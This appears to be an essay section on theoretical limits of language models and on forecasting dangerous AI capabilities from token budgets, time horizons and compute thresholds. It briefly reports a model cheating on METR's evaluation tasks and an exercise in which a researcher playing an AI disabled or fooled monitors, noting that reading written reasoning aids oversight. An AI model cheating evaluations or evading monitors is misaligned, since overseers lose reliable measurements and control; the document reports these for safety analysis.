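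Gold's function is constructed only to defeat one particular learner, so we can infer little from the proof about ordinary problems. The proof also applies to people, if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Hassabis may have meant only that the architecture could be trained to compute any given computable function. That is close to a claim about expressivity, and it doesn't establish what any actual training has achieved.

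### What the no-free-lunch theorem settles

Hassabis's concession about specialisation is based on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for learning from examples in 1996. The theorem is that all learners do equally well on inputs they have not seen, when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

A yes-or-no problem about strings of ten bits has a right answer for each of the 1,024 strings. If a learner has seen the answers for 1,000 of them, the other 24 can be anything, so 2²⁴ problems agree with everything it has seen. Any prediction it makes for an unseen string is right in exactly half of these problems. Averaged over all of these problems, it therefore gets 12 of the 24 right, and so does a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

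So no learner can do better than guessing on every problem, and LeCun is right if "general" means good at everything. But the average gives equal weight to all problems, and almost all of them are patternless lists of answers. Only a tiny fraction have a description noticeably shorter than the list, and the problems that people put into words belong to that fraction. A learner that favours simple rules can do well on most of these and do worse than guessing only on patternless problems, which nobody asks about.

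The theorem also assumes that the learner has only examples. The cup problem states its rule in words, so a system that understands the question only has to apply the rule, not guess it. Since the theorem applies equally to people and language models, it gives no reason to think that language models are less general than people.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 definition Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, built a preference for simplicity into their measure of intelligence. They consider an agent *π* that acts in every computable environment *μ* and earns an expected total reward *V*(*π*, *μ*) in each. The agent's intelligence is the sum over all environments of

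2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the exponent *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case. Still, the definition makes generality a matter of degree, so an agent can be far more general than a calculator without being universal.

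A problem with a short description can still take a long time to solve. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that many simple algorithms that would generalise well need more computation than a transformer uses on each input.

### The inference from circuits to "not general learners"

Theorists have also used the limits of a single forward pass as evidence against generality. *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, a 2023 workshop paper by Chen, Liang and Lin, models a general system as a *universal circuit*. This circuit takes an input and a description of any other circuit up to some size, and returns what that other circuit would output for the input. The description corresponds to a prompt.

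Chen, Liang and Lin prove that a model of polynomial size in *n* cannot perform every operation on inputs whose length is a power of log *n*. They also prove that a model with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and about log *n* bits of precision cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity *n*. They conclude that such models "are not general learners". They add that the models can memorise a polynomial number of cases, which might explain part of their success in practice.

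The limit on prompts assumes that a model must answer in one pass, so it does not apply to a model that writes out the value of each gate. Chen, Liang and Lin also want one model to handle every prompt, whereas many proofs about written steps choose different weights for each task. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) closes this gap by showing that a single fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt and enough written steps. This transformer needs nearly as few steps as one built for a single function. However, *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) notes that a very short chain of steps is not enough.

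The other limit still holds, but it applies to every finite system. If *n* is 1,024, then (log₂ *n*)² is 100, and a table of answers for all 100-bit inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself, so neither a model with weights and a prompt of practical size nor a person with a library can specify them.

Neither limit involves training, despite the word "learners" in the title. The positive theorem doesn't either, because its proof constructs the weights by hand and the prompt has to describe the function. In a conference talk on *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2026) open by asking whether language models can achieve AGI, then present Turing completeness as a central result about what lets them reason. But as evidence about generality, both kinds of theorem concern only expressivity.

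### Tests that measure breadth and depth

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure performance directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Ten abilities each contribute up to 10 percentage points:

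| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

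GPT-4 scores 27 on this measure, although the argument from language implies that it was already general. Its score is low partly because accepting any question in words earns no points for vision or hearing. Newer models may well score higher than GPT-5 did. The total also depends on the equal weights, which let a model offset a lack of long-term memory by doing well elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

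*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the ten-area definition with fixing its areas in advance, so that a developer cannot pick only those where a model does well. But a system could cover many areas without being able to cope with new conditions, and the definition does not require that ability. The definition is based on reliable success but does not fully specify how to elicit it, including whether performance with prompting is enough.

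Tests designed for people may also predict less about machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a good deal about a person from a few tests. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on *g*. It also recounts François Chollet's argument that a benchmark measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so a high score in one area is a poor guide to an untested one. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems "savants" when they far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* recounts, Schneider rejects the assumption that AI progresses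 in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superhuman.

Even within one area, problem size matters. In the working-memory tests, a system must update a short list after a series of operations, a task similar to a small version of the cup problem. Success on a short list does not show that the system can follow 1,000 changes.

Results on a random sample of tasks can support a claim about the whole collection they came from. If a system solves all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, its failure rate on the collection is probably below 1 per cent, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would solve all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. But nobody can draw at random from all the problems that people can put into words. Testers can instead choose a defined kind of work, have outsiders write new tasks of varying size after training has finished, and report every failure along with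 the prompts, tools and budgets. Epoch's tests follow part of this approach, but only for one organisation's work.

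## What the limits say about forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A forecast of dangerous capabilities estimates whether and when an AI system will be able to cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, for example by breaking into computer networks. Companies use such forecasts to decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to decide which models need supervision. Some theorems about language models prove that a system can compute anything, and others prove that it can't. These theorems seem to offer shortcuts to a forecast. Two tempting shortcuts lead to alarming forecasts, and two lead to reassuring ones.

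### "It accepts any request, so it can do any harm"

This argument assumes that a language model accepts any request a person can put into words, and that a system can carry out any request it accepts. The first assumption is nearly true, apart from limits on length. A model that refuses a harmful request has still accepted it in this sense, because it took the text as input. The second assumption is false, because the "42" program accepts a request for a cyberattack and only replies "42".

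Strong models also fail at some requests they accept. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although anyone can request such a project in one sentence.

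Input universality means a model needs more testing, because testers can list what a chess program might do but not every harmful request a language model might receive. A low success rate on harmful tasks isn't always reassuring, because one success may be enough to do harm.

### "One pass is weak, so the system is safe"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a version of the argument that a model can do only limited computation in one forward pass. They estimate that a pass over *N* tokens, with vectors of *d* numbers, takes about *N*²*d* operations, however hard the question is. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an equation.

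"Hallucination Stations" argues that a language model cannot carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs, and that any right answer is an accident. The argument relies on the time hierarchy theorem, by which a computer can solve strictly more problems if it has more time. The paper concludes that a language model, or an *agent* that uses one to take actions, must fail at tasks of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is less than the length of the prompt. It adds that a second agent can't in general check the first one's answer, because checking may take just as much work.

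A machine limited to a million steps can't finish a task that requires two million. But this reasoning doesn't apply to one of their main examples, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. A prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2*n*² tokens, so by their own formula a single pass performs at least 4*n*⁴*d* operations, which is more than the task needs. The limit on sequential steps doesn't rule the task out either, because matrix multiplication is in TC0.

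The theorem also counts only the tokens in the prompt. A model that writes *T* tokens makes *T* passes, so its total work grows with its answer. Another of the paper's examples is listing all 2ᵏ strings of *k* tokens drawn from a set of two, but a model that writes them all makes at least one pass for each.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning removes the limit, although they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They argue that each step still has the same limited complexity. But each step of a laptop's processor is limited too, and Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine shows how limited steps can together carry out any algorithm. Sikka and Sikka also argue that token budgets are far smaller than many tasks require. This is a real obstacle, but a developer can raise the budget, and the theorem doesn't give the budget at which a particular task becomes possible.

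Tools weaken the argument further. An agent can write a short program and run it, and the program's steps don't use any of the model's passes. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can, and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. Many agents in use combine the two in this way.

A tool can also check the answer. Sikka and Sikka consider an agent that must confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They rule out shortcuts, so the agent would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ other routes. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route in about *n*²2ⁿ steps, or roughly 400 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. With enough cities, every known exact method becomes too slow in the worst case, so neither an agent nor a person could check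 the answer.

Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that the system is safe, and Sikka and Sikka don't claim that it would. They call for "extreme care" where accuracy matters. An agent that controls industrial equipment could do damage by getting a calculation wrong. Someone who wants to cause harm rarely needs a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem, just as a driver can reach every city by a route slightly longer than the shortest.

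The weakness of a single pass can nevertheless help people supervise a model. If a harmful plan needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of them down, which is why researchers measure opaque serial depth. A METR progress report (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This protection depends on someone reading the text, and it weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

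### "With written steps it is universal, so every capability will come"

With unlimited steps and memory, a language model can carry out any algorithm. To conclude that it will acquire every dangerous capability, we need assumptions that this universality doesn't establish: that a suitable algorithm exists, that the model or its user will find it, that somebody can afford to run it, and that the capability needs nothing except computation.

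The argument from universality also can't be used to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Ordinary computers have been universal, apart from their finite memory, since the 1940s, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved the same of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The argument leads to the same forecast for a computer from 1950 and an AI agent from 2026, so it can't help anyone decide which of them needs safeguards.

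Some tasks need information or materials that computation can't supply. A model can't deduce a randomly chosen password from a description of its owner, and generating more tokens doesn't make concrete set faster. These obstacles may delay a harmful project long after a model can do all the reasoning it requires.

Universality refutes the forecast that a capability will never arrive because transformers can't carry out long procedures. If a skilled person can do a task at a computer by following a known method, no known barrier in principle prevents an agent with written steps, storage and tools from doing it too. How well a given agent does the task has to be measured.

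### "The problem is intractable, so the capability will not come"

Cryptography, the use of mathematics to protect data, is the clearest test of this argument. Ciphers protect messages because nobody knows a practical way to recover the key. One might conclude that breaking a cipher is intractable for any computer, so no AI system will do it.

Nobody has proved that today's ciphers are hard to break. Someone who has a message and its scrambled form can usually check a guessed key quickly. For a family of ciphers with keys of any length, finding the key is therefore a problem in NP, and if P equals NP, a polynomial-time method exists. A proof that no such method exists would also prove that P and NP differ, which is an open question.

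Even that proof wouldn't be enough, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, while a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key. A cipher based on a problem with a few very hard instances and millions of easy ones would be useless.

Public-key encryption lets anyone scramble a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can read it. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026), Pimpale warned that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported improved attacks on two algorithms, but these attacks did not affect systems in use.

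Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

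The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't assess the danger themselves.

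The discoveries show that "intractable" may mean little in a forecast. For these systems, it meant that mathematicians had looked for a fast method and not found one, which is good evidence until a much stronger searcher starts looking. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that the same searches can also increase confidence in the schemes that survive them.

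Willison (2026) quotes a similar hope from the cryptographer Matthew Green, with two exceptions. AI might undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, or we might live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world where secret-key ciphers can be secure but public-key encryption can't.

Some limits hold even against a cleverer attacker. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A billion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Better reasoning doesn't reduce the number of keys, so forecasters can safely rule out this exhaustive search, but not a method that avoids the search or an attacker who steals the key.

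### What a forecast needs instead

A useful forecast starts from a particular task. It estimates how many steps must be done in sequence, how many tokens the task takes and what they cost, which tools the system needs, how reliable it must be, and whether anyone can check whether it succeeded.

Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark tests a harmless example, rebuilding an existing program from scratch. *More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't on work that would take a human engineer weeks. Suppose an agent uses a billion tokens to rebuild a program with 2,000 functions, writing 100 million tokens and reading the other 900 million.

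Agents can write many of the functions at the same time, but they must make repairs one after another when each fault appears only after the previous one is fixed. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need about 12 days to write 100 million tokens. Extra agents shorten this only where parts of the work are independent.

*OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the agent's reading would cost $1,800 and its writing $1,000. Most companies and many individuals could afford the total of $2,800, so cost would do little to delay this capability.

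The agent needs a computer where it can run code and see error messages. It also needs files to store its work, because a billion tokens would fill that model's context window more than 950 times.

If an agent writes 2,000 functions, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about two in a billion. If tests expose 99 out of 100 faulty functions and the agent fixes those, the chance rises to about 82 per cent.

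Such tests are easy to make for this task because the original program supplies the right output for any input, so an agent can run both versions on thousands of inputs and compare the results. If a client instead asked for a new program that customers would enjoy using, the work might take as many steps, but no quick test would reveal most of the faults. A model's success at rebuilding software is therefore much weaker evidence that it could fulfil the client's request. AISI finds that extra computation seems to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics.

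Harmful tasks also vary in how quickly an attempt can be tested. An attacker knows at once whether a guessed key decrypts a message, but other plans would need slow physical trials that a larger token budget can't replace.

### How scores rise with the budget

Evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of tokens, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised the budgets, replaced old text with a summary when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On five of the benchmarks they compared the results with those at the usual published budgets:

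| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

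The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench barely improved even with hundreds of times as many tokens, so more steps don't help on every task. The figure for FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The scoring also favours large budgets. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. These scores may therefore overstate performance on tasks where answers can't be reliably checked.

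In cybersecurity, the evaluators tested ten models on 71 practice exercises that require finding a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the results do not show the most these models could do. AISI reports that about 8 per cent of the exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Another exercise, a simulated attack on a network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

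In earlier work on such exercises, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens. Evaluators can use this pattern to estimate results at budgets larger than they can test, but only over a limited range, because the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

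Larger budgets matter more for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, solved them more consistently. Comparing models at a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress.

### Time horizons and what they miss

METR summarises such results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half of the time. A simple version of the calculation assumes that a model succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability

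1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. A horizon measured at 50 per cent is therefore a poor guide to work that has to be right every time.

The horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity exercises that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so a forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller budget would expect models to reach a given horizon later.

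AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. These are only rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster with task length than the nearly proportional relation that AISI fitted to its data. But longer tasks still need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some measurements because, without it, the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

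METR has the same shortage of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. The same article describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure it in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

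Changing the tasks needn't change the estimates much. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. The newest models are the hardest to measure. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 tasks meant to establish an upper limit on its abilities, but the results did not establish one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

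Evaluators still have to judge risk with these instruments. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October, three METR researchers agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training preventing harm, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

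This reasoning uses a capability limit as evidence of safety, but the limit comes from tests and experience with the models, not from a theorem about transformers, so it may not hold for the next model or a larger budget. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows that the margin may be narrow. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

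### Why training thresholds miss work done while answering

Some laws use the amount of computation in training as an early sign of danger. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but nobody knows in advance how many tokens users will use on a task.

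But the amount of training stays the same however long a model works on an answer. In AISI's tests, the leading models had a time horizon of 2 hours at one budget and 14 hours at another with the same weights, so a threshold on training can't distinguish the two cases.

Adding the computation used for an answer to the training total wouldn't solve this, because that computation can be too small to affect the total and still determine whether the model finishes the task. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 10¹⁹ operations to process 50 million tokens. That is a millionth of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

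The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth as much computation needs about 25 (10¹·⁴) times as much computation per answer to perform equally well. If that rate held, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁵ by using 25 times as much computation on each task, while staying well below the threshold for training computation.

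Longer answers can make up for less training only up to a point. MIRI finds that the gains from longer answers eventually level off, and that models with more training score higher at any given answer length. Larger models also gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, which matter most for many dangerous capabilities. The best performance therefore still requires a lot of training, so a training-compute threshold can identify many of the models that deserve close testing. The threshold becomes less reliable if developers train a model's successor on its long answers, because some of the computation behind the successor's abilities then happened outside its own training run.
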